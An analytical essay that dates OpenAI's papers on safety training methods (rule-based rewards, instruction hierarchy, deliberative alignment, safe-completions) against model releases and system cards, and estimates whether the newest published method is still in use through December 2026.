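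Testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. This comparison can't show how much the techniques contributed, because GPT-4.5 was also larger and had more pretraining.

In the same system card, OpenAI described the instruction hierarchy, which was already public, in much more detail than the new methods. It cited the 2024 paper and explained that it had collected examples of system messages conflicting with user messages and trained GPT-4.5 to follow the system message. It also published test results, including those of the maths-tutor test, in which GPT-4.5 withheld the answer 77% of the time, a score between those of GPT-4o and o1.

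OpenAI may have considered the new techniques commercially valuable, or not worth a paper. They don't seem to have been mainly about safety. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 inherited many of its earlier safety measures, including refusal training, and the model scored 34% on StrongREJECT, no better than GPT-4o (37%) and well below o1 (87%). The thumbs-up reward also concerned how much people liked the answers. Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI publishes its safety training but not the methods that make its models pleasant to use, and it has since left some safety training undescribed as well.

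If OpenAI had published the GPT-4.5 techniques on December 5, 2026, the lag would have been 646 days, longer than for any of the four published methods.

### Papers that OpenAI has not tied to a released model

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that points out errors in ChatGPT's code to help human raters catch more of them. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to integrate similar models into its RLHF labelling. OpenAI presented this as a plan and named no product. If it went ahead, customers would have used models trained on ratings that people made with a critic's help, but outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

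Confessions are at an earlier stage. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its answer on whether it had followed its instructions. The report earns reward only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. OpenAI presented the work in December 2025 as a proof of concept, with monitoring as one possible use. Like GPT-5 Mini-R in the IH-Challenge paper, this version of a released model was trained for an experiment, so it doesn't count as a deployment.

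*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an older paper, may be more closely connected to a product. In it, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model to study how people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4.5 and data from smaller models could refer to a practical method developed from this work, but it could just as easily refer to something unrelated, and OpenAI cites no paper beside it. If the two are connected, the table lists the same method twice, as a paper without a model and as a model without a paper.

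### What OpenAI names in its model and system cards

From August 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI's model and system cards became less useful for identifying training methods. The period begins with gpt-oss, a pair of publicly downloadable models that OpenAI released on August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5. OpenAI wrote in their model card that it had used deliberative alignment and trained them to follow the instruction hierarchy.

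OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, issued for GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, relies on earlier documents, describing the safety approach as "largely the same" as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. This is positive evidence that the approach continued, although "largely" leaves room for changes that OpenAI didn't list.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September 3, is much longer, but most of it covers tests and safeguards. The last entry in the table is for OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through its safety overview point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

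| Document | Which of the four methods OpenAI names | Paper cited for them | Other training, with no paper cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss model card | Deliberative alignment and the instruction hierarchy, as training | Yes, both | Reinforcement learning similar to o3's |
| GPT-5 card | Safe-completions, as training; the instruction hierarchy, in tests | Yes, for safe-completions | Router trained on user behaviour; reward against sycophancy |
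| GPT-5.2 card, introduction | None directly; refers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra card, training and safety sections | Safe completions and the instruction hierarchy, in tests | No | "Alignment Values Training"; new robustness techniques; adjustable refusals; protections for users under 18 |
| GPT-6.2 card, safety overview | None | – | Changed refusal boundaries (possibly without new training) |

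The term "safe completions" has a different meaning in the GPT-6 Astra card than in the 2025 paper. In the card, it is the heading for a group of tests. The main measure, the "safe completion rate", is the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions don't break OpenAI's policies, so a one-line refusal would pass. In the paper, a safe-completion was a partial answer, distinct from a refusal. OpenAI separately checks whether Astra refuses harmless requests, but neither test establishes that OpenAI multiplied helpfulness by safety when it trained the model.

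The heading is fairly new. The card for GPT-5.6, the previous generation, opened its chapter on model safety with a section called "Disallowed Content". The newer heading reappeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, and in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and dates from October 26. The headings show only that OpenAI renamed a section, not that it dropped safe-completions for GPT-5.6 and revived them for GPT-6.

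OpenAI also still uses the older vocabulary in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around "model refusal training" and calls one of its biology tests a refusal evaluation. This wording is no better evidence that OpenAI went back to the training it used for o3.

OpenAI does not name deliberative alignment in the training section of the Astra card. It says there that reasoning allows its models to follow "specific guidelines and model policies we've set", which is close to how it described the method before naming it in December 2024. The section is mostly standard wording. OpenAI begins by saying that it trained Astra, like its other models, on diverse datasets, and it wrote much the same about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6. The section on data and training in the GPT-5.6 card is less than a page long.

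A later section of the Astra card, "Alignment Values Training", gives slightly more detail. OpenAI has the model work through many different examples that apply the Model Spec's principles to real situations. It also teaches the model to think through particular problems, such as using common sense as an agent, responding to signs of a mental health crisis and recognising prompt injections. This could be a broader form of deliberative alignment, with the Model Spec in place of the narrower safety specifications. But OpenAI doesn't explain where the examples come from, whether the model sees the Spec while writing them or what earns a reward. It also cites no paper.

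OpenAI is similarly vague about the techniques behind Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which it calls "new robustness safety training techniques" in the overview. According to its description of the tests, half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so other attacker models must have supplied some of that data.

Prompt injection is the exception. OpenAI writes that Astra's training extends its GPT-Red approach, in which the model trains against an automated attacker, and cites its earlier publication on the subject. This ties a described method to a released model, as the GPT-4o mini launch post did for the instruction hierarchy. In the new card, "instruction hierarchy" refers to one class of attack, in which a user tries to override the system or developer message, and Astra resisted 99.99% of these attacks.

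These omissions are only weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped a method. When it dropped two prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", it said so in the Astra card and explained that recent models had saturated them. The card's training and safety sections contain no such announcement about any of the four methods. The GPT-5 card's introduction and training section also didn't name deliberative alignment, even though the model's safety training built on it.

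Changes to a model's behaviour are similarly ambiguous. According to the overview that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks. This may have involved more training, or OpenAI may only have changed a setting, since it had already trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary could be made stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk.

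## Does OpenAI publish only after shipping or replacing a method?

OpenAI published one of the four papers three months before any customer could use the method, one on the day of release, and two after release. The table gives the lags in days, including those calculated from other defensible dates.

| Method | First release | Full paper | Lag | Lag to first description | Lag under other dates |
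|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | March 14, 2023 (GPT-4) | July 24, 2024 | +498 | 0 | +6 if GPT-4o mini was the first model with separate propositions; +599 with the arXiv date |
| Instruction hierarchy | July 18, 2024 (GPT-4o mini) | April 19, 2024 | −90 | −90 | −230 if only a flagship counts (o1, December 5, 2024) |
| Deliberative alignment | September 12, 2024 (o1-preview) | December 20, 2024 | +99 | 0 | +15 if o1 was the first model with the full method |
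| Safe-completions | August 7, 2025 (GPT-5) | August 7, 2025 | 0 | 0 | +5 with the arXiv date |

Some lags depend heavily on which dates are used. The lag for rule-based rewards, for example, could be anywhere from 6 to 599 days. But no choice of dates moves a paper from before its method's release to after it, or the reverse. The paper closest to switching is the one on safe-completions, which OpenAI published on the day of release or, by the arXiv date, five days later.

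OpenAI released two of the methods well before publishing papers on them. It described the idea behind each on the day of release but held back the full recipe and the experiments.

### The claim that OpenAI publishes only after shipping

The instruction hierarchy refutes the claim that OpenAI publishes only after shipping or replacing a method. The paper came out in April 2024, and in July OpenAI described a model as the "first model to apply" the method. Unless that statement was wrong and OpenAI was already using the method in April, publication came first. The paper also reads like work that had not reached a product, since Wallace and colleagues wrote that they were confident more data collection would fix their models' needless refusals.

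RLHF is another counterexample, though a less certain one. OpenAI published it 305 days before releasing text-davinci-003, the first model on sale that sources clearly connect to the full method.

Three of the four papers came out at or after the method's release, which is only weak evidence of a tendency. If a coin toss had decided each time whether OpenAI published before release, at least three of four papers would still have come out at or after release 31% of the time. With RLHF included, the count is three of five. The sample also contains only methods that OpenAI chose to publish, so it can't show how the company treats the others. One counterexample is enough to refute the rule that OpenAI publishes only after shipping or replacing a method, but this sample can't establish how often OpenAI ships first.

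### The claim that OpenAI publishes only after replacing

None of the four papers clearly supports the claim that OpenAI publishes only after replacing a method. In July 2024, OpenAI called rule-based rewards "a key component" of its safety measures and planned to use them in future models. That December, it described deliberative alignment as "the latest advancement in our efforts". The safe-completions paper came out with the first model known to use the method. OpenAI had not yet shipped the instruction hierarchy when it published the paper on it.

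OpenAI has an interest in presenting its published work as current, so its own descriptions are imperfect evidence. But they are consistent with the release dates. On the day each paper on refusals came out, OpenAI had not released any model it described as using a newer approach.

OpenAI published its work on rule-based rewards in the July post, before it released o1-preview. Mu and colleagues submitted the paper to arXiv on November 2, 2024, 51 days after that release. Using the arXiv date as the publication date would therefore make it look as if OpenAI had published the method only after shipping its successor.

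The timing of the July post is the best reason for suspicion. Only 50 days later, OpenAI released o1-preview with "a new safety training approach". OpenAI was almost certainly training o1-preview by July, and some people at the company must have known that reasoning models would learn safety differently. OpenAI may have felt free to publish the method because it was about to matter less.

This is possible, but the other papers don't fit the pattern. OpenAI published the deliberative alignment paper 230 days before it released a flagship with a newer approach, and it used the method for o3 in the meantime.

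It is also unclear whether o1-preview's training replaced rule-based rewards or was added to them. In the o1 system card, OpenAI wrote that o1 "inherits our earlier safety mitigations", including training to refuse harmful requests. In the conclusion of its August 2025 post, OpenAI discussed rule-based rewards for GPT-4 and then safe-completions for GPT-5, without mentioning deliberative alignment. This could mean that the GPT models kept rule-based rewards while the o-series used deliberative alignment.

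Outsiders can't test the weaker claim that OpenAI publishes a method once a replacement is in development, because they don't know when OpenAI starts work on a method. That claim would also be true of almost any paper from a company that releases new models every few months.

### Whether the lag has shrunk

For the three methods that deal mainly with refusals, the lags in order of release are +498, +99 and 0 days. This decline is only weak evidence of a move towards prompt publication, because three different numbers in random order would decrease by chance one time in six.

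The trend also depends heavily on the first number. If GPT-4o mini was the first model to use the refined form of rule-based rewards, the sequence becomes +6, +99 and 0. Adding RLHF and the instruction hierarchy to the original figures gives −305, +498, −90, +99 and 0, with no obvious trend.

The known lags for recent methods also skew short, because a method that OpenAI first used in 2026 can have a known lag today only if OpenAI published it quickly. OpenAI described "Alignment Values Training" in the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 3, 2026, and no paper on it was known by December 5, 93 days later. If OpenAI publishes one next year, the average lag for recent methods will rise.

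### How long a paper described the newest method

A lag of 99 days is a minor delay for a method that lasts ten years and a serious one for a method that lasts four months. A better measure for readers is coverage, the share of a method's time as OpenAI's newest approach to refusals during which the full paper was available:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N - \max(R, P)}{N - R}$$

$R$ is the date of the method's first release, $P$ is the date of the paper, and $N$ is the date OpenAI released a flagship model with a newer approach. If $P$ is later than $N$, coverage is zero. If the paper comes after the release but before the replacement, coverage is 1 minus the ratio of the lag to the method's lifetime.

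The main estimate assumes that OpenAI switched from rule-based rewards to deliberative alignment with o1-preview, and then to safe-completions with GPT-5. On that assumption, rule-based rewards were the newest approach for 548 days, from March 14, 2023 to September 12, 2024, and the paper on them was available for the last 50. Deliberative alignment was the newest approach for 329 days, and its paper was available for the last 230.

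| Assumption | Rule-based rewards | Deliberative alignment | From GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at o1-preview and GPT-5 | 50 of 548 days (9%) | 230 of 329 days (70%) | 280 of 877 days (32%) |
| Changes at o1 and GPT-5 | 134 of 632 days (21%) | 230 of 245 days (94%) | 364 of 877 days (42%) |
| Only GPT models count as flagships | 379 of 877 days (43%) | – | 379 of 877 days (43%) |
| Changes at o1-preview and GPT-5, arXiv date for rule-based rewards | 0 of 548 days (0%) | 230 of 329 days (70%) | 230 of 877 days (26%) |

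The third row is included because o1-preview was an unusual flagship. At launch, OpenAI limited subscribers to 30 messages a week with it and wrote that GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term. Most people who used ChatGPT that autumn were probably using a GPT model. This row assumes that OpenAI kept using rule-based rewards in those models until GPT-5. OpenAI had said it planned to do so, but it has confirmed their use only up to GPT-4o mini.

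Under every assumption, outsiders had no full paper on OpenAI's newest approach to refusals for more than half of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Most of that time was the wait for a paper on rule-based rewards. The suspicion that OpenAI publishes late is therefore partly right, although OpenAI doesn't always ship or replace a method before publishing a paper on it. The figure for time without a full paper ignores partial descriptions, such as the early rubrics in the GPT-4 report, which were available for the whole period.

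For safe-completions, coverage is 100% however long the method lasts, because the paper came out on the day of release. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2's safety training as "largely the same" as that of earlier GPT-5 models. This is the last clear sign that it was still using the approach, and it puts the covered period at 126 days or more. The instruction hierarchy is not in the table because it deals with conflicts between instructions, but its paper was also available for the method's whole time in products.

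### Why the papers came out when they did

OpenAI did not explain the timing of its papers on refusals in the posts that accompanied them. Four explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Competitive secrecy | Long lags, launch documents without the details a rival would need, and no paper on the most valuable methods |
| Conference schedules | Papers that appear around submission deadlines or conferences |
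| Time needed to write | Lags of weeks or months, whatever the method's commercial value |
| Timing to launches | Papers on the same day as product announcements |

OpenAI gave competition as a reason for withholding information when it launched two models that used post-training methods. In the GPT-4 technical report, it cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency. When it released o1-preview, it listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the model's raw chain of thought from users.

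Neither statement is about papers on safety training, and OpenAI printed several of the grader's rubrics in the same GPT-4 report. Secrecy could explain why OpenAI left out how to calculate the weights and waited 16 months to publish the formula. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the instruction hierarchy, because OpenAI published the training recipe before using it, and for safe-completions, because OpenAI published the reward formula on launch day.

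Publishing deliberative alignment may have given OpenAI's competitors little help. The method starts with what OpenAI calls "an o-style model" trained to be helpful, and the post doesn't explain how to build one. Competitors needed their own reasoning model to use the method, and building that model was the harder problem. If OpenAI reasons this way, it would publish safety training fairly freely and keep the training behind a model's abilities private. This is conjecture, but it fits OpenAI's silence about the techniques in GPT-4.5.

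Accounts from former staff give some support to the idea that OpenAI has increasingly restricted publication. *On closed door AI safety research*, a forum post that collects accounts from several companies, cites a July 2025 essay in which Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that much of OpenAI's safety work remains unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the post's author that getting approval to publish had become harder over the past few years, and that it was especially hard to publish a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

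The two anonymous accounts are second-hand, and none of the three accounts concerns the four methods. The researcher's remark about problems and solutions does fit the fact that OpenAI published its fullest criticism of refusal training in the paper that introduced safe-completions. But the remark was about policy research, so the match may be a coincidence.

Google DeepMind has a more formal system, according to an April 2025 report in the Financial Times. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the rules impose a six-month embargo on certain papers and require several approvals. The embargo applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI,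 according to the summary in *On closed door AI safety research*. Former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

OpenAI can't have applied a general six-month embargo to finished papers, because the safe-completions paper cites a source accessed one day before publication. Such an embargo would matter a great deal for methods used only briefly. If OpenAI had published its deliberative alignment paper six months after o1-preview, coverage would have been about 45% instead of 70%.

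Conference schedules explain part of the timing of the paper on rule-based rewards. The ICML workshop at which Mu and colleagues presented an early version may have determined the month of publication, and the NeurIPS schedule probably accounts for the late arXiv submission. Neither accounts for most of the 498 days between deployment and publication. Both conferences take place every year, so OpenAI had earlier opportunities to submit a paper on a method it had been using since March 2023. It could also have published without a conference, as it did with the safe-completions paper.

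OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its work stays private because papers take effort to write. *Hello World*, the first post on its separate alignment research blog, describes the blog as a place for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", including work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. In *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog*, Naomi Bashkansky of OpenAI's alignment team wrote that she had found more safety research inside the company than she expected, and that much of it had no place to be published because it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog.

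Similar pressures seem to exist at Anthropic, which reportedly has a policy of publishing safety research even at a commercial cost. *On closed door AI safety research* reports that a lead researcher there said staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work it would take. The post says that ordinary causes, such as the time publishing takes, probably explain most unpublished safety research.

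Writing time is a natural explanation for deliberative alignment's 99-day delay, because a team might need about that long after a launch to finish experiments and write them up. It could also account for some of the 16-month delay with rule-based rewards, because Mu and colleagues trained new models for controlled comparisons and the method had changed since GPT-4, but 16 months is a long time for that work. OpenAI had the safe-completions paper ready on launch day, which shows that it can do so when it plans to, so a long writing time partly reflects how much priority the company gives to publishing.

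Two of the four papers came out on the day of a major product announcement, the safe-completions paper with GPT-5 and the deliberative alignment paper with the o3 preview. It is unknown why OpenAI didn't publish the deliberative alignment paper with o1, 15 days earlier. The paper may not have been finished, or OpenAI may have wanted to present a safety result alongside a more capable model.

Launches can explain a difference of a few weeks in when a paper appeared, but not a delay of more than a year. The link between launch and publication is weaker for rule-based rewards, as OpenAI published the paper on them six days after releasing GPT-4o mini. There is no such link for the instruction hierarchy paper or for the March 2026 follow-up on IH-Challenge, for which OpenAI trained only an internal model.

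OpenAI may have had a practical reason to publish its work on instruction conflicts early, since the protection depends partly on how outside developers build their products. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues warned that many developers put their task, such as "Summarize the following text", in the same message as text from a third party, so a model can't rank one above the other. They advised putting the task in the system message and the text in the user message. Developers who read this in April 2024 had three months to change their products before GPT-4o mini came out. The paper doesn't connect the advice to a planned release, so it is a guess that this influenced OpenAI's timing.

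## What the latest papers reveal about how current models are trained

OpenAI published its safe-completions paper, the newest of the four, on August 7, 2025. By December 5, 2026, the paper was 485 days old, and OpenAI's flagship had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The paper may no longer describe how OpenAI trains its models if the company has changed its methods since publication.

### Two opposed arguments

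The continuity argument favours trusting the latest paper:

1. OpenAI's latest paper describes a method that it has already put in a product.
2. OpenAI keeps using the methods it puts in products.
3. The latest paper therefore describes how OpenAI trains its models now.

The staleness argument leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. OpenAI publishes a method some time after adopting it.
2. OpenAI changes its methods quickly.
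3. The latest paper therefore describes how OpenAI used to train its models.

Researchers who write about closed models have to take a position on this. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on attacks against the software that connects language models to tools, relies on something like the continuity argument. It says that providers "deliberately train models" to respect the ranking of roles, and cites earlier work as support. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is more careful. It describes the 2024 instruction hierarchy as a three-level scheme trained on GPT-3.5, and adds that "no published recipe" goes beyond three or four levels, which doesn't rule out unpublished methods that do.

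The staleness argument gets some support from the former OpenAI engineer who wrote that much of the company's safety work remains unpublished, though unpublished work isn't necessarily used in a product. While waiting for the general release of GPT-5.6, Mowshowitz relied instead on its system card, which he called "the best hint as to what is going on" with the model.

OpenAI published the instruction hierarchy paper three months before any product used the method, which counts against the premise that the latest paper describes a shipped method. IH-Challenge may be another case, since OpenAI has named no released model that it trained on the dataset. A defender of the continuity argument can reply that the premise doesn't have to hold for every paper. Readers can check whether it holds for the paper they are using. For safe-completions, OpenAI wrote, "We incorporated this approach into GPT-5".

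The assumption that OpenAI keeps using its methods has held up less well. Rule-based rewards were its newest approach to refusals for 548 days, and deliberative alignment was for 329 days. The best defense of this assumption is that OpenAI tends to replace only part of a method. Safe-completions changed the reward but kept deliberative alignment's way of producing training examples, and all three methods score the model's answers against a written policy during reinforcement learning. This defense supports broad claims about OpenAI's training much better than precise claims about what the reward measures.

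Even a paper that OpenAI publishes promptly becomes a less current guide to its models as time passes. OpenAI's papers have come out anywhere from 90 days before release to 498 days after it, and the most recent came out on the day of release. That paper, on safe-completions, is now almost as old as OpenAI's use of rule-based rewards was when the company published that method.

The argument that the papers are out of date therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI changes its methods. OpenAI releases models far more often than it announces new safety training. In December 2025, it called GPT-5.2's safety approach "largely the same" as that of earlier GPT-5 models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes that model's approach as "similar to previous models in this series", apart from new cybersecurity protections.

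However, this wording became vaguer and then disappeared. The introduction to the GPT-5.6 card, from July, has no such sentence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports alignment improvements in everything from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The safe-completions reward is a form of grading during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI may have changed it. Or OpenAI may have changed only how it grades other behaviour, since the results in the same passage are about agents respecting security boundaries and staying within their authorised scope.

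### Three past readers

Imagine three people who each relied on OpenAI's latest paper, at times when the outcome is now known.

OpenAI first used the instruction hierarchy method in July 2024, in GPT-4o mini. It had released its new flagship, GPT-4o, in May, less than six weeks after the paper on the method. The paper had not tied the method to any product, so a reader could have wrongly assumed that GPT-4o used it.

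A reader in August 2024 had much better evidence, but would still have been wrong about the main method used to train OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI had just published its work on rule-based rewards, said it had used them since GPT-4, and planned to keep using them, so the reader would have expected the next flagship to rely on them. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with deliberative alignment. The reader may have been partly right, since OpenAI may have kept using rule-based rewards alongside it.

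Deliberative alignment also uses a language model to grade answers against written rules, so a reader who predicted only that much in August would have been right.

A reader in January 2025 could have correctly predicted that o3 would use deliberative alignment. OpenAI had written in December 2024 that it used the method for its o-series, and had previewed o3 the same day. The prediction would have been wrong only if OpenAI had changed its method for a model it had already shown. OpenAI named the method in o3's system card in April 2025, and later wrote in the safe-completions paper that the training described in the December paper was "used for OpenAI o1 and o3". But readers did not learn until August 2025 that OpenAI had also given o3 refusal training.

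Three cases chosen with hindsight can't give a success rate, but they suggest that the time between a paper and a model's release is a poor guide to whether the model used the paper's method. GPT-4o came out less than six weeks after the instruction hierarchy paper, and o1-preview came out 50 days after the post on rule-based rewards. The only correct prediction was about o3, which had the longest gap, 117 days. The January reader was right because OpenAI had already linked the method to that line of models, whereas the May reader had only a paper to go on and the August reader had only a plan.

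### A survival estimate

The dates also allow a rough estimate of how long a method remains OpenAI's newest approach to refusals. Suppose that OpenAI is equally likely to replace its newest method on any given day, however long it has used that method. The chance that a method lasts more than $t$ days is then

$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/m}$$

where $T$ is the method's lifetime and $m$ is the mean lifetime. The two complete lifetimes, 548 and 329 days, add up to 877, so the estimated mean is 438.5 days. For safe-completions, $t$ is 485 days, and the formula gives a 33% chance that the method is still the newest.

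Two lifetimes are very little to estimate a mean from. The standard 95% confidence interval for a constant replacement rate is

$$\frac{2 \times 877}{11.14} \le m \le \frac{2 \times 877}{0.484}$$

The numbers 11.14 and 0.484 are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, two for each observed replacement. The mean could therefore be from 157 to about 3,600 days. Safe-completions has a 5% chance of still being the newest method at the low end of that range and an 87% chance at the high end.

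Later statements from OpenAI help somewhat if they show that it was still using a method on a given day, because the count of elapsed time can restart from that day. If methods are replaced at a constant rate, one that has lasted a year is no more likely to be replaced soon than a new one.

| Last evidence of use | Days until December 5, 2026 | Chance with a mean of 438.5 days | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
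| Release of GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 485 | 33% | 5% to 87% |
| GPT-5.2 card, December 11, 2025 | 359 | 44% | 10% to 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking card, March 5, 2026 | 275 | 53% | 17% to 93% |

The last row takes the word "similar" as confirmation that OpenAI was still using safe-completions, which is generous.

The estimate also depends on which models count as flagships. It is the same whether OpenAI switched to deliberative alignment with o1-preview or with o1, because the two lifetimes add up to 877 days either way. But if only GPT models count, OpenAI replaced its approach only once in those 877 days, so the estimated mean doubles and the chance of an approach lasting 485 days rises to 58%.

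The constant rate is a simplification. OpenAI changes methods when it releases models, so a newer method is fairly unlikely to appear before the next major release and much more likely to appear with it. Even a perfect estimate would give only the chance that a method is still the newest, not the chance that it is still in use, because OpenAI could introduce a newer method and keep using the old one alongside it.

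### Why direct statements count for more

The instruction hierarchy shows how such an estimate can mislead. The same mean lifetime, applied from the release of GPT-4o mini on July 18, 2024, would have given it a 19% chance of lasting the 721 days until July 9, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to follow platform and developer policies on risky computer actions "in line with our approach to instruction hierarchy". Four months earlier, it had made the same point about its models in general.

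One sentence from OpenAI about how it trained a model can be much stronger evidence than the estimate. Suppose OpenAI is 100 times as likely to write that it trained a model with safe-completions if it did as if it didn't. The figure is invented, but false statements of this kind should be rare, since many employees would know they were false. By Bayes' rule, reading the statement multiplies the odds that it did by 100. A starting chance of 5% becomes 84%, 33% becomes 98%, and 87% becomes 99.9%. The uncertainty about the mean lifetime made the estimate nearly useless, but it hardly matters after such a statement.

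A method's absence from a system card is far less informative than its presence. If OpenAI leaves half of the methods it uses out of its system cards, a card that doesn't mention safe-completions lowers the chance that the model was trained with them only from 33% to about 20%.

The sentence in the GPT-5.6 card confirms that OpenAI trains models to rank instructions, but not that it still uses the data from the 2024 paper. In an August 3 addition to the card, OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 on an "updated version of our instruction hierarchy environments", with clearer grading that is harder for a model to exploit. OpenAI had evidently kept developing the work under the same name.

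A familiar name may also refer to something else. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" that is very similar to a measure it called "not_unsafe" in the GPT-5.6 card two months earlier.

A model's behaviour is weaker evidence of how it was trained than a statement or a name. *When Context Gets Root* argues that ordinary training data can teach a model to rank instructions even if nobody designed it to. Much of the data consists of conversations in which the assistant obeyed the system message, and the model learns the pattern. A model could therefore behave as if it had gone through instruction hierarchy training when it hadn't, or keep the behaviour after the company dropped the method.

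In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its protection against cyber misuse "layers post-trained model refusals, system level safety classifiers" and offline detection. A user who gets no answer may therefore be unable to tell whether the model's training or another layer was responsible.

### What a paper settles and what it leaves open

Some of what a paper establishes will remain true however OpenAI trains its next model. For example, the safe-completions method existed by August 2025, OpenAI used it for GPT-5, and it was built on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI had used for o1 and o3. The safe-completions paper is also good evidence of what the method does under controlled conditions, although the models it compared were not the ones OpenAI sold.

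The papers reveal much less about quantities. They sometimes give the number of prompts in an experiment, but a production run may use far more or far fewer. The EU's AI Act has produced one official figure for GPT-6 Astra. In the public summary of the model's training content, OpenAI chose the highest available range for text, "More than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). The form gives totals by type of content, such as text or images, so the figure doesn't show how much of the text was for safety training.

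The papers also omit reward weights. Mu and colleagues released code and example synthetic data for fitting the weights of rule-based rewards, so anyone can repeat the calculation, but not with OpenAI's production data. Safe-completions doesn't need weights to combine helpfulness with safety. But OpenAI also trains its models on many other tasks, and the paper doesn't disclose how heavily OpenAI weights safety prompts relative to mathematics or programming.

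OpenAI has also published only fragments of its real policies. For illicit behaviour, it considers whether an answer gives procedural guidance, helps with troubleshooting, discloses sensitive data or supplies ideas. A reader can use that list to guess how the policy treats clear cases, but borderline cases depend on the policy's full text and on how the safety reward model applies it, neither of which OpenAI has published.

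Other stages of training may affect the same behaviour. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6 Astra card that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data, having previously used cautious instructions in the prompt to discourage this. None of the four papers covers this training, which could change how a model weighs caution against finishing a task.

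A paper also can't establish present use, because that requires evidence from after its publication.

### A procedure for dating a claim about training

The following steps would test a claim that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra with safe-completions. They also work for other methods and models.

1. **Narrow the claim.** "Trained with safe-completions" could mean that OpenAI taught the model to give partial answers, or that it multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score. OpenAI could keep one and drop the other, so each needs its own evidence. Take the claim about the reward.

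2. **Date the paper from OpenAI's own copy.** Citations can be off by a year. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* lists the deliberative alignment paper under 2025, though OpenAI published it in December 2024. Revised copies can mislead too. One copy of the safe-completions paper is dated August 11, 2025, but OpenAI's post, which links to the paper, is dated August 7.

3. **Find a statement that connects the method to a released model.** A plan doesn't count, and neither does an experiment on an internal version. Here the paper names GPT-5, so the reward was in use in August 2025.

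4. **Work backwards through the system cards from the newest model.** Stop at the latest statement that OpenAI still used the method, and copy its exact words. For safe-completions, the clearest is the December 2025 sentence about GPT-5.2. The March 2026 sentence about GPT-5.4 Thinking is later but vaguer. Neither one mentions the reward, so both support the claim only indirectly. Check the change log as well, because OpenAI revises cards after publishing them.

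5. **Look for changes since that statement, and check whether they affect the same part of the training.** OpenAI reported changes to its grading for GPT-6 Astra, which could include the safe-completions reward. The adjusted refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz relays, are weaker evidence of a change, because OpenAI could have moved them without touching the reward.

6. **Use a survival estimate only for the time that no statement covers, and give the range.** Counting from December 2025, the chance that safe-completions is still the newest approach is 44%, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 91%. The chance that OpenAI kept this exact reward could be lower, since it might have adjusted the formula without announcing a new method.

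7. **Put the dates in the claim.** The evidence supports this version: "OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplied helpfulness by safety, and in December 2025 it described GPT-5.2's safety approach as largely the same. Whether it used that reward for GPT-6.2 Astra is unknown."
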